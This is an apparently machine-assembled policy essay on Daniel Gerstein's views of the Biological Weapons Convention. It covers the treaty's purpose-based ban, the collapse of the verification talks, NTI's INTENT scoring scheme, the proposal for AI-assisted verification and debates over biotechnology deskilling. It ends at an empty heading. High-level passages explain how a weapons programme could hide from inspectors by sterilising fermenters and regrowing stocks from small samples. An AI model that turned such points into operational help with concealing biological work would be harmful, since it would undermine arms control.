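# Daniel Gerstein on the Biological Weapons Convention and the control of new biotechnology

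## The treaty and Gerstein's work on it

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans developing, producing, stockpiling and acquiring biological and toxin weapons. It was the first treaty to outlaw the production of a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. By May 2025 it had 189 member states, and Israel, Egypt and Syria were among the few non-members. Daniel Gerstein, a researcher at the RAND Corporation (an American policy research institute) and a former US defence and homeland security official, has written about biological weapons since the 2000s. In *National Security and Arms Control in the Age of Biotechnology* (2013) he called the BWC "the most important arms control treaty of the 21st Century". He argues that the spread of biotechnology makes the treaty matter more, but that its means of securing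 compliance remain weak.

### What the treaty bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of biological weapons in war. It left states free to build and keep them, and several governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice the Protocol was a promise not to use them first. The United States and the Soviet Union both ran biological weapons programmes while it was in force. In 1968 Britain proposed that negotiators deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and in 1969 President Nixon shut down the American offensive programme. The Soviet Union dropped its objections to a separate treaty in March 1971, and that August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts.

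Article I is the core of the resulting text, and *The INTENT Framework* (2025), a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, quotes its definition of a biological weapon. Members may never hold biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", if the types and quantities have no peaceful justification such as preventing disease or protecting people against it. They also may not hold weapons, equipment or delivery systems designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

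The BWC bans agents according to their purpose, type and quantity, rather than by listing specific germs. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under it, a state may keep anthrax bacteria or botulinum toxin for a peaceful purpose, as long as the amount suits that purpose. *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety*, a paper on biological security, describes the criterion as serving both a comprehensive ban on weapons and the protection of legitimate work.

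A laboratory might grow anthrax bacteria and expose vaccinated animals to them. The treaty allows this work if the aim is to learn whether the vaccine would protect people, but prohibits it if the aim is to learn whether a strain intended for a weapon would overcome an enemy's vaccine. The cultures, cages, safety cabinets and most of the laboratory notes may be identical in both cases. Quantity sometimes reveals the purpose, since no vaccine trial needs tonnes of bacteria, but at the scale of an ordinary experiment an outsider learns little from counting flasks.

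Specialists call knowledge, equipment or material "dual use" when it serves both peaceful and hostile ends. The term covers much of biology, so the US government also has a narrower category, "dual use research of concern", for legitimate research with a particular potential for misuse. Gerstein presented the Department of Homeland Security's approach to such research to a Senate committee in April 2012; FedScoop's *Testimony* contains the transcript.

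A ban based on purpose does not go out of date as a list would, because it already covers organisms that nobody has made yet. NTI notes that the definition went largely uncontested for decades, in the absence of major technological disruptions, and that this began to change this century. But somebody has to judge intent, and governments disagree about intent even when they agree on the facts. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on several secret American projects, including Clear Vision, which aimed to build a working cluster munition for biological agents. The Bush administration said the work was defensive. Several international lawyers answered that the allowance for peaceful purposes applies to agents and toxins, and that Article I bans munitions whatever the builder's motive. A defender of the project could reply that a copy built for testing was never "designed" for hostile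 use, and the treaty's text does not plainly settle the matter.

Article I does not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons, because the negotiators thought the Geneva Protocol had already done so. In 1996, members declared that any use would also violate the BWC. The other fourteen articles are brief. They require members to destroy or convert existing stocks, not to help any state or private group get biological weapons, to take the measures needed to enforce the ban at home, and to assist any member endangered by a violation. Article X also gives members a right to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Importing countries have long invoked that right against exporters that refuse to sell.

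### The machinery

Unlike the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, the BWC has no international organisation or inspectors behind it. It also has no verification procedures, such as declarations and inspections, for judging whether states comply, and an attempt to negotiate some collapsed in 2001. On 7 December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told delegates in Geneva that the treaty still has no permanent body to follow developments in science, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

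A member that suspects another of cheating has two formal routes. It can call a consultative meeting of the member states, as Cuba did in 1997 when it accused the United States of dropping a crop pest from aircraft. Twelve states submitted reports on the Cuban charge, and nine of them found that the evidence did not support it. The member can also complain to the UN Security Council, which may open an investigation that all members must cooperate with. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto an investigation, including one into their own conduct. Russia made the only complaint so far, in 2022, over supposed American weapons work in Ukraine, for which there was no good evidence.

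Members try to reassure one another through confidence-building measures, yearly reports that they agreed in 1986 to exchange. The reports cover research centres, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, efforts to publish research, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues describe the measures as a substitute for verification, in which states try to raise confidence in their compliance by being open about what they do. Reports for the previous calendar year are due by 15 April, though *How to submit* (2024), guidance from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says a late report is much better than none.

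Only slightly more than half of the members submit reports. An earlier version of the same research, *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024), also raises doubts about whether the submitted reports are complete and accurate, and finds that hardly anyone analyses them. The United States, for example, had left Clear Vision out of its declarations, and the lawyers who objected to the munition also objected to the omission. The reports are politically binding, which means that members have promised to submit them but face few consequences if they don't.

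The Review Conference, a meeting of all members normally held every five years, makes decisions about the treaty. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* cites the policy analyst Jez Littlewood's count of more than 140 additional "understandings" that these conferences have reached since 1980 on what the treaty means and how to carry it out. None is legally binding, and each required consensus, so a single delegation could have blocked it.

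The 2022 Review Conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, covers the group's August 2026 session in Geneva. The chair, a Brazilian ambassador, began by asking delegations to confirm in the formal meeting the passages they had already accepted in informal talks, but somebody objected to the first paragraph. "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody," the chair replied. By the next morning members had formally agreed on 90.6 per cent of the draft, but agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if they do not adopt the whole document. The group has to report to the next Review Conference, due in 2027. CBW Events reports that the ordinary annual meetings of 2023 and 2024 could not hold substantive discussions at all.

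A small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva services all this. In *The U.S. Needs to Exercise Leadership at the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015), a RAND commentary he wrote a year before the Eighth Review Conference, Gerstein put the unit's staff at three and complained that even a proposal to enlarge it had failed at the 2011 review conference. He thought the 2011 conference had done little more than preserve the status quo. He also wrote that countries "consistently fail to report" their biological activities and that just over a third of members had passed the national laws the treaty calls for.

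### Gerstein's career

Gerstein spent his first career in the US Army, mostly in communications, with an early period working on conventional arms control. According to his curriculum vitae, on file with the U.S. House of Representatives, he holds a doctorate in biodefense from George Mason University, with a 2008 dissertation on the potential for a bioterror attack. From 2009 to 2011 he was principal director for countering weapons of mass destruction in the policy office of the Secretary of Defense, where he managed the office's positions on several arms control agreements, including the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

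In August 2011 he moved to the Department of Homeland Security as deputy head, and for a time acting head, of its Science and Technology Directorate, which had five laboratories and a budget of over $1 billion a year. On 7 December he gave a talk on the department and the BWC at the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. The White House (2011) had announced that Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, would give the American opening statement that day. He attended for the US government, a few months after leaving the Pentagon office that handled the treaty, and later described the meeting as disappointing. He had served in the administration whose policy he described in 2015, when he wrote that the United States "strongly opposes" verification while a growing majority of members support it.

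Gerstein joined RAND in December 2014. *Daniel M. Gerstein*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists his present post as senior policy researcher at RAND. He is also secretary of the board of FAS, a policy organisation, and teaches as an adjunct at American University in Washington.

### The 2013 book

Gerstein published *National Security and Arms Control in the Age of Biotechnology* in May 2013, while still at Homeland Security. The book has 240 pages and eight chapters. The first chapter covers the events that led to the treaty, the second covers biotechnology and its implications, and the third is called "Ten Reasons Why the BWC Matters." The book then goes through the treaty's articles, the Review Conferences and the dispute over verification ("To Verify or Not to Verify"), and ends with two chapters on the treaty's future and the way forward. Seven annexes contain the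 treaty, the ten reasons, material on confidence-building measures, arms control definitions, principles of verification and national implementation, and a statement by US ambassador Donald Mahley.

Pandora Report's *GMU Alum Dr. Daniel Gerstein’s New Book*, a notice in a George Mason biodefense newsletter, describes ten reasons as central to Gerstein's book. It says they make the BWC the century's most important treaty "that most people have never heard of", but doesn't list them. The publisher's description gives more of the reasoning, saying that the treaty will become more important as biotechnology advances exponentially and that its strength and enforcement are at a crossroads.

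Read that way, "most important" is a judgement about stakes, not about how well the BWC works. By the usual measures, it works worse than other arms control treaties. The general purpose criterion lends the claim some support. Because the ban already covers whatever biologists learn to make, every advance in the field gives the treaty more to govern without changing its text or adding to its machinery.

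In a 2015 RAND commentary, Gerstein argues that a deliberate biological attack could kill or infect hundreds of thousands of people, and that for forty years the BWC has served as an international norm against one, meaning a shared expectation that such an attack is unacceptable, whether or not anyone can enforce it. He then responds to the objection that good public health systems would provide much of the same protection. By his account, official attention has drifted since the anthrax letters of 2001 from deliberate attacks towards natural outbreaks such as pandemic influenza and Ebola. But a properly prepared weapon need not behave like the natural disease, and could expose victims to doses so far beyond the lethal level that vaccines and drugs fail. If he is right, preparing for epidemics leaves a gap that only prevention can fill, and the BWC is the treaty that deals with prevention.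 The argument shows why a ban is worth having, but not how much this one restrains anyone.

The endorsements printed with Gerstein's book come from admirers, though Seth Carus, a weapons specialist at the US National Defense University, was unusually frank. He found the book compelling on the treaty's relevance and on how governments keep debating old issues while biology changes. He also wrote that Gerstein "provides few answers but asks all the right questions". Randall Larsen, who had directed a congressional commission on weapons of mass destruction, thought the book showed that the BWC is the best available mechanism for containing the threat, though "far from a panacea". Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University recommended it as required reading for people in arms control and biotechnology policy.

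Gerstein wrote about terrorism before he turned to the treaty, in *Bioterror in the 21st Century* (2009), which grew out of the same years as his dissertation. After 2013 he wrote mostly short commentary, including two 2016 articles on gene editing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In the title of one, he asked whether the convention could survive the editing tool CRISPR. In *Time to Bolster Global Biological and Chemical Defense Capabilities* (2019), written for an Indian defence institute, he complained of "evident indifference" towards both the BWC and its chemical counterpart. By then he was also stressing deskilling, in which a technique comes to need less training, money and equipment, and he expected it to put increasingly sophisticated biotechnology into more hands.

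## Why compliance with the treaty is hard to check

The BWC bans biological agents by their purpose, so anyone who wanted to prove a violation would have to show what a laboratory's work is for. Nuclear inspectors can make a simpler check by weighing a country's enriched uranium and comparing the result with what its government declared.

### What an inspector would have to prove

An inspection team visiting a plant that makes anthrax vaccine for cattle would find fermenters, freeze-dryers, a sealed laboratory and a freezer full of anthrax bacteria, all of which the plant needs and a weapons programme could use. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (Fluegel 2025), gives this as the reason some specialists now think true verification may be impossible. Defence laboratories need the same things, and Gregory Koblentz,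 writing for Rorotoko about his book *Living Weapons*, calls the overlap between civilian, defensive and weapons work a "multiuse dilemma".

The amount of bacteria inspectors count at a plant is a poor guide to how much the plant could make a month later, because bacteria multiply. A government does not need to keep a stockpile that inspectors could find. It can keep a small frozen sample and a working vaccine plant, and grow the rest when it wants to.

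Staff can also get rid of evidence within hours by destroying cultures and sterilising the fermenter. Vaccine makers sterilise their fermenters between batches anyway, so a clean one proves neither compliance nor a violation. Modern methods can sometimes detect genetic traces that remain after cleaning, but a trace of anthrax in an anthrax vaccine plant only confirms what the owner has already declared.

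Inspectors therefore have to ask for notebooks, order books and interviews with scientists, and the owners of the sites object. A strain and the recipe for growing it may be most of what a biotechnology company owns. A defence laboratory's files show which agents worry the government and which of its protective measures failed. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found that fears of exposing commercial and defence secrets both lay behind American policy. They quote Nikita Smidovich, a veteran of the UN inspections in Iraq, who thought the chemical industry had accepted inspectors partly out of "historical guilt" over its role in chemical weapons. Drug companies had no such history, and by his account they never accepted intrusive inspections.

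Without inspections, even well-informed people cannot be sure which countries have biological weapons. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Drawing on public US assessments, participants judged that Russia and North Korea probably have significant stocks of biological weapons and that Iran probably does not, but they could not tell whether China does. Some questioned how serious the threat was because little public information corroborates the official assessments.

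### How the protocol talks collapsed

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's biological weapons programme alarmed governments, who were also negotiating a chemical weapons treaty with detailed inspection rules. BWC members asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, whether similar rules could work for biological weapons. VEREX assessed 21 possible measures. In September 1993 it reported that combinations of them would strengthen the BWC, but that some of the necessary technology still had shortcomings.

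From 1995 to 2001 a second body, the Ad Hoc Group, met for 24 sessions to write a legally binding protocol. It had a model to hand. Dando and Whitby (2025) describe the traditional approach to checking an arms treaty as a mixture of declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections, which a member can demand at a site it suspects. The protocol also had to deal with definitions, confidence-building measures and the sharing of technology under Article X. Negotiators put disputed wording in square brackets, and their last draft contained more than a thousand pairs. (Revill and colleagues counted 1,222 opening brackets and 1,221 closing ones.)

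In 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text. China, Cuba, Iran, Pakistan and three other states wanted to go back to the bracketed draft. On 25 July, the American ambassador Donald Mahley rejected the compromise. In a statement that Dando and Whitby quote, the United States argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter cheats, and would "put national security and confidential business information at risk".

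The same inspections can be too weak to catch a cheat and intrusive enough to expose secrets, so these complaints are compatible. An inspector can learn exactly how a company grows its strain and still have no idea whether anyone meant to make a weapon from it. The claim about deterrence is harder to defend. A government that expects inspectors has to disguise its programme, coach its staff and worry about defectors, which is a burden even if the inspectors never find proof.

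The American rejection set off the collapse of the talks, and many delegations were angry. In *Allergic Reaction*, her critique of the American response, Rosenberg pointed to broad support in both American parties since the Nixon years for strengthening the ban. But according to Revill and colleagues, other major powers shared the American concerns to some extent, and most Western governments had already dropped the word "verification" in favour of phrases like "enhancing confidence". That autumn somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and newsrooms. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, written afterwards, called the legal prohibitions on biological warfare "flawed and incomplete".

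### Gerstein's evidence of weakness

The Obama administration published a national strategy on biological threats in 2009, partly to set goals for the treaty's 2011 Review Conference. Gerstein, who worked on the treaty, wrote in a 2015 commentary for RAND that the strategy had not fully achieved this. The conference made no progress on verification, although he noted that some close American allies support it.

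He supported this with figures, some of which have since changed. In The Cipher Brief in 2016, he wrote that only a third of members file yearly reports. Slightly more than half now do. The support unit, whose size he had complained about in 2015, still had three staff when Revill and colleagues published their study in 2022. His figure of about a third for national laws came from an analysis he did not name, and it is hard to update because the result depends heavily on what counts as a law. National implementation remains on the agenda of the current talks.

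Gerstein offers the reporting and legislation figures as evidence that "global compliance has been lacking". They are good evidence that members neglect the treaty's paperwork, but hardly any evidence of who is breaking the treaty. A country that files no report and has no law on biological weapons may simply have few laboratories and a small foreign ministry, while a government with a secret programme can pass the law and file its reports on time.

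The next Review Conference, in November 2016, went no better. In his 2019 article, Gerstein wrote that it was widely seen as a missed opportunity. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, called for a return to negotiations on a protocol. He wrote that this "would be a non-starter for the United States and several other nations", which question whether compliance with the BWC can be verified, given that biology has both peaceful and military uses. Delegates also discussed export controls and a scheme to match donor countries with recipients, but agreed on little. Even the work plan for the years up to the following conference fell short of what many had hoped. The only tangible result he could find from the 2018 annual meeting was a working capital fund.

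In his 2015 and 2019 articles, Gerstein reports the American position without endorsing or rejecting it. In 2015 he listed the lack of progress on verification among the disappointments of the 2011 conference, which suggests some impatience, but he did not call for a protocol. In 2019 he explained the American objection in a single sentence. He was more definite about procedure, writing that a majority of states supported many of the substantive proposals at the biological and chemical review conferences of those years, but that the consensus rule limited what they could do.

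### The case for partial checking

Those who want to reopen the question of verification do not promise certainty. BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*, from a network of campaigning organisations, addresses the argument that imperfect checks would lull members into a false sense of security. It replies that the same objection could be made to almost every verification regime. That is fair, since governments have used chemical weapons despite a treaty with inspectors. Still, the objection has more force in biology than elsewhere, because a clean inspection report is weaker evidence of compliance when a programme is easier to hide.

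Experts disagree partly because they define verification differently, as UNIDIR (2024) found when it asked several of them what the term means for the BWC. Malygina defines it as methods and procedures that members have adopted by consensus, and distinguishes it from measures that merely increase transparency. By that definition, the BWC has no verification and may never have any. Littlewood thinks a single government or a region can carry out verification, and that the arrangement need not be reciprocal. If so, a government with good intelligence could start now, though it might have trouble persuading others of its findings.

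Revill and colleagues propose a smaller package of measures instead of a return to the old protocol, whose desirability they think has become "virtually an article of faith" for some states. Members would repeat the VEREX exercise with today's tools, including microbial forensics (tracing an organism's origin from its genetic and chemical characteristics) and open-source data. They would also write down what happens when one state accuses another, including how to investigate a suspect facility, because Revill and colleagues see little use in good detection technology without an accepted procedure for invoking it. Members would also need a larger support unit, a body to review new science and closer contact with industry.

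Talks in December 2023 gave this approach some encouragement. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, reports that delegates held three days of constructive discussion, moved beyond the old dispute over the protocol and recognised that forensic and open-source methods had improved since the 1990s. He also warns of a gap between what is technically possible and what governments will accept.

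The INTENT framework, which NTI published in 2025, is an attempt to get round the question of purpose altogether. Assessors would score a laboratory or plant from 1 (good) to 4 (alarming) on four indicators:

- **Technical risk:** whether it holds dangerous agents without justification or proper containment.
- **Executive oversight:** whether it has a biosafety committee, training and accountable senior scientists.
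- **Negligence:** whether safety plans, dual-use assessments or staff vetting are missing.
- **Transparency:** whether it refuses audits or peer review, hides its protocols or describes its aims vaguely.

They could then average the four scores to place the facility in a tier. Tier 1 means full alignment with international standards, and Tier 2 means probably peaceful work with patchy safety. Tier 3 covers clear violations of safety norms, concealed research or unexplained activities. Tier 4 means strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, and could justify a formal investigation. The designers assume that missing safeguards can substitute for proof of intent. They also hope that a graded score will cause less offence than a finding that a country broke the treaty.

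Averaging the scores can mislead, as two invented cases show. A poor university keeps dangerous strains in an ordinary freezer, has no biosafety committee and loses its records, but allows anyone to visit. It might score 3, 4, 4 and 1, for an average of 3. A military laboratory is secretly growing far more of an agent than any vaccine study needs. It has an excellent safety committee and carefully vetted staff, because its directors want to protect their workers, and it shows visitors some of its protocols. It might score 4, 1, 1 and 3, for an average of 2.25. The university scores worse than the weapons programme, whose average is close to the tier for work that is probably peaceful.

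Assessors could look more closely at any facility with a single score of 4, but this would flag many legitimate defence laboratories, because they keep secrets too. The scheme would work best at finding sloppy laboratories and unexplained stocks at sites the assessors already know about, which would be useful because accidents can also start outbreaks. It would be poor at finding undeclared sites. Member states would also decide together which facilities to visit, so a host would probably learn of an inspection early enough to clean up.

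NTI concedes that the BWC has no trained auditors, data systems or evaluation procedures for such a scheme, that companies and governments might fear espionage, and that poorer countries could struggle to meet the standards without help.

### The AI proposal and the talks in Geneva

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after 24 years of American resistance. Fluegel notes that Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant". He thought diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about its technical merits, but by early December he saw the opening starting to close because the United States had not followed up.

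The United States never supplied the details, and it submitted no working paper. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by someone who has observed BWC meetings for 29 years, describes the lunchtime event that the United States held in Geneva on 15 December. The first question on the flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen DNA orders. He did not raise verification until his last paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" and did not mention AI.

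Some of the uses DiNanno suggests are sensible. Software could compare the neglected yearly reports with published papers and company records to identify laboratories that a government forgot to declare. But it would still rely on what people chose to publish or submit, and a secret programme leaves little such material. Software would also be no better than a person at working out a plant's purpose from a list of its equipment. DiEuliis, a consultant to the US National Defense University, and her co-authors add that states could manipulate such systems to hide activity and distort data.

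Many participants at the Livermore workshop welcomed the president's initiative as a bold change in American policy, but others pointed to its unclear origins, the lack of a public plan and the power of suspect countries to veto it. The summary of the meeting describes the BWC as still important but "incapable of dealing with suspicions about compliance by its most powerful members".

Meanwhile, the chair of the working group that members had set up in 2022 wanted a final report in December 2025, but the delegations could not finish and gave themselves three more weeks of meetings in 2026. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that should have acted on the report, and the meeting ended after a day. The draft report proposed another working group to develop measures to detect and deter violations, "including possible legally binding measures", so even adopting the report in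 full would have led only to more negotiations on verification.

Five negotiating days remained after the August 2026 session. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress on a proposed body to review new science, including how often it would report. States still disagreed about transfer controls, with some wanting easier access to materials and technology and others defending their right to refuse exports. The final session opened on 7 December 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week so that it could go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. States were still discussing how to strengthen compliance and verification.

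## How new biology and AI widen access to weapons

A treaty between governments works best when only governments can build the weapon. Gerstein thinks biological weapons stopped meeting that condition some time ago, and he argued this in two RAND commentaries in 2015. In *To Know the Future of Biological Weapons, Look to the Past*, published in April, he wrote that the spread of biotechnology had "effectively ended the state monopoly on biological weapons". In December, in a commentary on the coming Review Conference, he wrote that the world was "literally one rogue microbiologist away" from a potentially devastating attack.

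### Gerstein's chain of reasoning

Gerstein argued that laboratory equipment was getting cheaper and that methods that would have deserved a Nobel Prize ten years earlier had reached secondary schools. This deskilling lets more people use those methods. In 2019 he added that companies were taking up biology for manufacturing, electronics, sensors and environmental clean-up, and that their demand spreads dual-use technology to more countries and individuals, whether or not anybody wants a weapon.

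In the April commentary, Gerstein wrote that a few bio-manufacturing experts with a home laboratory and equipment from the internet could now do what took the resources of a state in 1969, when the United States gave up its own biological weapons programme. If states lose their monopoly on this work, a treaty whose members are all states would seem to cover a shrinking share of the danger.

As the capability spreads, Gerstein wrote, the BWC and national laws on dangerous organisms "will become increasingly more relevant". The treaty binds governments, but it requires them to enforce the ban on private individuals at home. A microbiologist working in a garage probably lives in a member country, whose government is supposed to have made his project a crime. Missing national laws therefore matter a good deal if the worry is private individuals, though even a good law only helps if the police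 find the person in time.

The chain conflates two groups of people. The bio-manufacturing experts and the rogue microbiologist already have years of training, whereas deskilling is about people who don't. The world had plenty of microbiologists in 1990, so anyone who thinks a single one became enough to make a weapon in 2015 has to explain what the new tools gave that person. The example of secondary schools adds little support, because a pupil who alters a bacterium in class relies on the skill of the supplier who prepared the ingredients and the teacher standing by. The pupil also follows a tested protocol and uses a harmless organism that grows easily. The example shows that one technique has become easy under those conditions, not that an untrained person could carry out a dozen techniques in sequence without help.

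*Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, a RAND report by Del Castello and Willis (2025), proposes a repeatable method for estimating how a technology's maturity and spread affect people's ability to develop harmful agents. Distinguishing maturity from spread is useful because a technique can work well in a few laboratories and nowhere else. But the method relies on expert estimates, and the report recommends consulting a wider variety of experts.

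### CRISPR and the 2016 articles

CRISPR is a gene-editing method adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. A short strand of RNA guides a protein to cut an organism's DNA at a chosen place. When the cell repairs the cut, it often disables the gene. The repair can also insert a new sequence, but this is harder.

In February 2016 James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, listed gene editing under weapons of mass destruction in his annual threat assessment. *Top U.S. Intelligence Official Calls Gene Editing a WMD Threat* (2016) quotes Gerstein, who worried about both engineered pathogens and accidents. He said accidents could be catastrophic "since the genome is the very essence of life". That reason is weak because it applies equally to edited brewing yeast and does not explain how an edited organism would escape, spread or hurt anyone.

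Gene drives raised a more specific worry. An ordinary edited gene passes to about half of an organism's offspring, while a gene drive passes to nearly all and can spread through a wild population. Flagg's *CRISPR in International Affairs* describes work at Imperial College London to fight malaria with a drive that makes female mosquitoes sterile. A hostile or careless user might damage crops or wildlife with a similar drive. But gene drives rely on sexual reproduction, so they generally cannot spread through bacteria or viruses, and in humans they would take centuries to spread.

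The first of Gerstein's two 2016 articles, *How genetic editing became a national security threat*, appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Its summary lists dangers from accidental releases to biological attacks and says that CRISPR can alter plants, animals and people "rapidly and irreversibly". In the second, on the BWC, he wrote that policymakers must seriously consider whether advances in biotechnology have made the treaty "obsolete", in a passage that Flagg quotes.

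CRISPR does little to weaken the wording of the ban, since the general purpose criterion covers edited pathogens too. Any threat it poses to the treaty would come from increasing the number of laboratories whose purpose nobody can check. By 2016 a company called the ODIN was selling CRISPR kits to hobbyists for $140, and its founder dismissed concerns about them.

### From access to a working weapon

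Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, two American scholars of weapons programmes, think that people who reason like Gerstein skip the hardest part. Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel (2016), in *Gene drives*, noted that each big advance since the early 2000s had brought warnings that biological weapons would soon be easier, cheaper and faster to make. Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley (2018), in *Anticipating emerging biotechnology threats*, trace such warnings back to at least 1986, when a Pentagon official, Douglas Feith, told a congressional committee that biotechnology meant "new and better biological weapons" for any country willing to cheat. Thirty years later, Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley found little evidence that any state or terrorist group had used the new techniques to make such a weapon.

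The Soviet Union tried to make weapons using genetic engineering, but according to Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley, technical, organisational, political and economic obstacles kept it from producing viable ones. It had more success with natural pathogens, which it did turn into weapons. Feith's prediction also assumed that governments would want whatever biology made possible. Dozens of countries have had the necessary laboratories for decades, and most have never started a weapons programme, so the technology cannot be what determines whether a country starts one.

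Much of the difficulty comes from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily write down. Scientists learn from colleagues what a healthy culture looks like and which small deviations will ruin a week's work. Published protocols leave this out, partly because their writers no longer notice that they know it. A secret group has few colleagues to learn from and can hardly ask outsiders why an experiment failed. It also needs several specialists who trust each other enough to work together for months.

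Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley found similar problems with CRISPR. Its protein sometimes cuts in the wrong places, the software for predicting those mistakes missed many of them, and the cell repairs the cut with its own machinery, which the scientist does not control. They discuss at length a 2017 study that reported nearly 1,400 unexpected small mutations in mice. Critics pointed out that the study compared two treated mice with a single untreated one, and the journal retracted it in 2018 because it lacked key controls. The retracted study is weak evidence that CRISPR is unreliable, but the dispute does show that experts struggled to agree on what their tool had done.

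The technical part of this objection is weaker now, because British and American regulators had approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease by the end of 2023. Precision also matters less to someone who wants to do harm than to a doctor. The part about people and organisations remains more convincing, since companies needed many specialists to bring that treatment to patients.

The usual example of a group that lacked only the skill for a biological attack is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money, premises, university-trained scientists and years without much police interference. Ziden writes that it attempted an anthrax attack in Tokyo in 1993 but used a harmless strain by mistake. The cult later turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 1984, followers of an Indian guru in Oregon had made 751 people ill with salmonella in the largest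 bioterrorist attack in American history, which required hardly any technology and killed nobody.

Aum is only one case, though, and its mistake was elementary. One competent adviser might have caught it, so the case is reassuring only if the next group also lacks such an adviser.

The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are a closer match for Gerstein's rogue microbiologist. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory had sent them, but he died before prosecutors could charge him, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone did not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his skill and material through a long career at a government laboratory, and deskilling played no part. The case is therefore a good reason to worry about insiders but weak evidence about hobbyists with $140 kits.

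Piers Millett, a biological weapons expert, separated these dangers in the Future of Life Institute's *Genome Editing and the Future of Biowarfare* (2018). He thought the most likely attacks would come from people with little skill, using familiar methods and doing limited harm. The attacks with the greatest impact would need sophistication and resources that were still hard to get. In his sentence about the microbiologist, Gerstein combines the wide availability of the first kind of attack with the consequences of the second.

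Nobody is known to have carried out a devastating biological attack in the eleven years since he wrote it. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds that terrorists since 2001 have only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) likewise describes limited success. If the chance of a devastating attack is the same each year, *p*, then the chance of eleven years without one is (1 − *p*)¹¹. That is 57 per cent if *p* is 5 per cent, and about 9 per cent if *p* is 20 per cent. The record therefore counts heavily against the view that an attack was likely within a few years, but it cannot show whether the annual risk is one in twenty or one in a thousand.

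It is also unclear why nothing happened. The work may be too hard, or the people who could do it may not want to. Gerstein's commentary asked readers to imagine the Islamic State with large-scale biological weapons, which assumes the group has both the motive and the skill. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that talk of unconventional weapons has become "fantastical" and that nightmare scenarios have come to dominate policy. Their title is a fair criticism of the phrase "one rogue microbiologist away", which implies that an attack is possible without indicating how many people are pursuing one.

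### The 2024 report on synthetic pandemics

Gerstein, Espinosa and Leidy (2024) take a more cautious view than Gerstein's earlier work in *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*, a RAND report on the risk that somebody could cause a pandemic with an engineered virus. They expect more potential terrorists to have access within ten years to the knowledge and capabilities of synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts or organisms. The Sociable's *Advances in biotech increase potential for synthetic pandemics, bioterror attacks*, a hostile commentary, quotes the report's main passages.

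The paper still makes the deskilling argument, including the example of students doing what was state of the art ten years before. It argues that skilled individuals, groups or countries would be very likely to succeed in making a synthetic pathogen that can spread between people. Whether that pathogen would cause a pandemic is less certain, because random mutation and natural selection act on a circulating virus, and its makers cannot know whether it will become more or less transmissible or severe. An attack might devastate the people it first reached and then die out. The paper adds that an engineered pandemic might be no worse than a natural one such as COVID-19.

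Gerstein and colleagues assume that a state-backed terrorist group would face few limits, that any attacker would need some skill both to engineer the pathogen and to carry out the attack, and that a successful attack would not necessarily start a pandemic.

The assumption about state sponsors is hard to reconcile with the 2015 claim. If a government's help removes most of the limits on a terrorist group, then groups without that help still face serious limits, and the state monopoly has weakened but not ended. The assumption about skill is also partly consistent with Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. However, the report assumes both points, so it is not evidence for them. It also does not refute the older warning, since an attack can kill many people without starting a pandemic.

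### What AI adds

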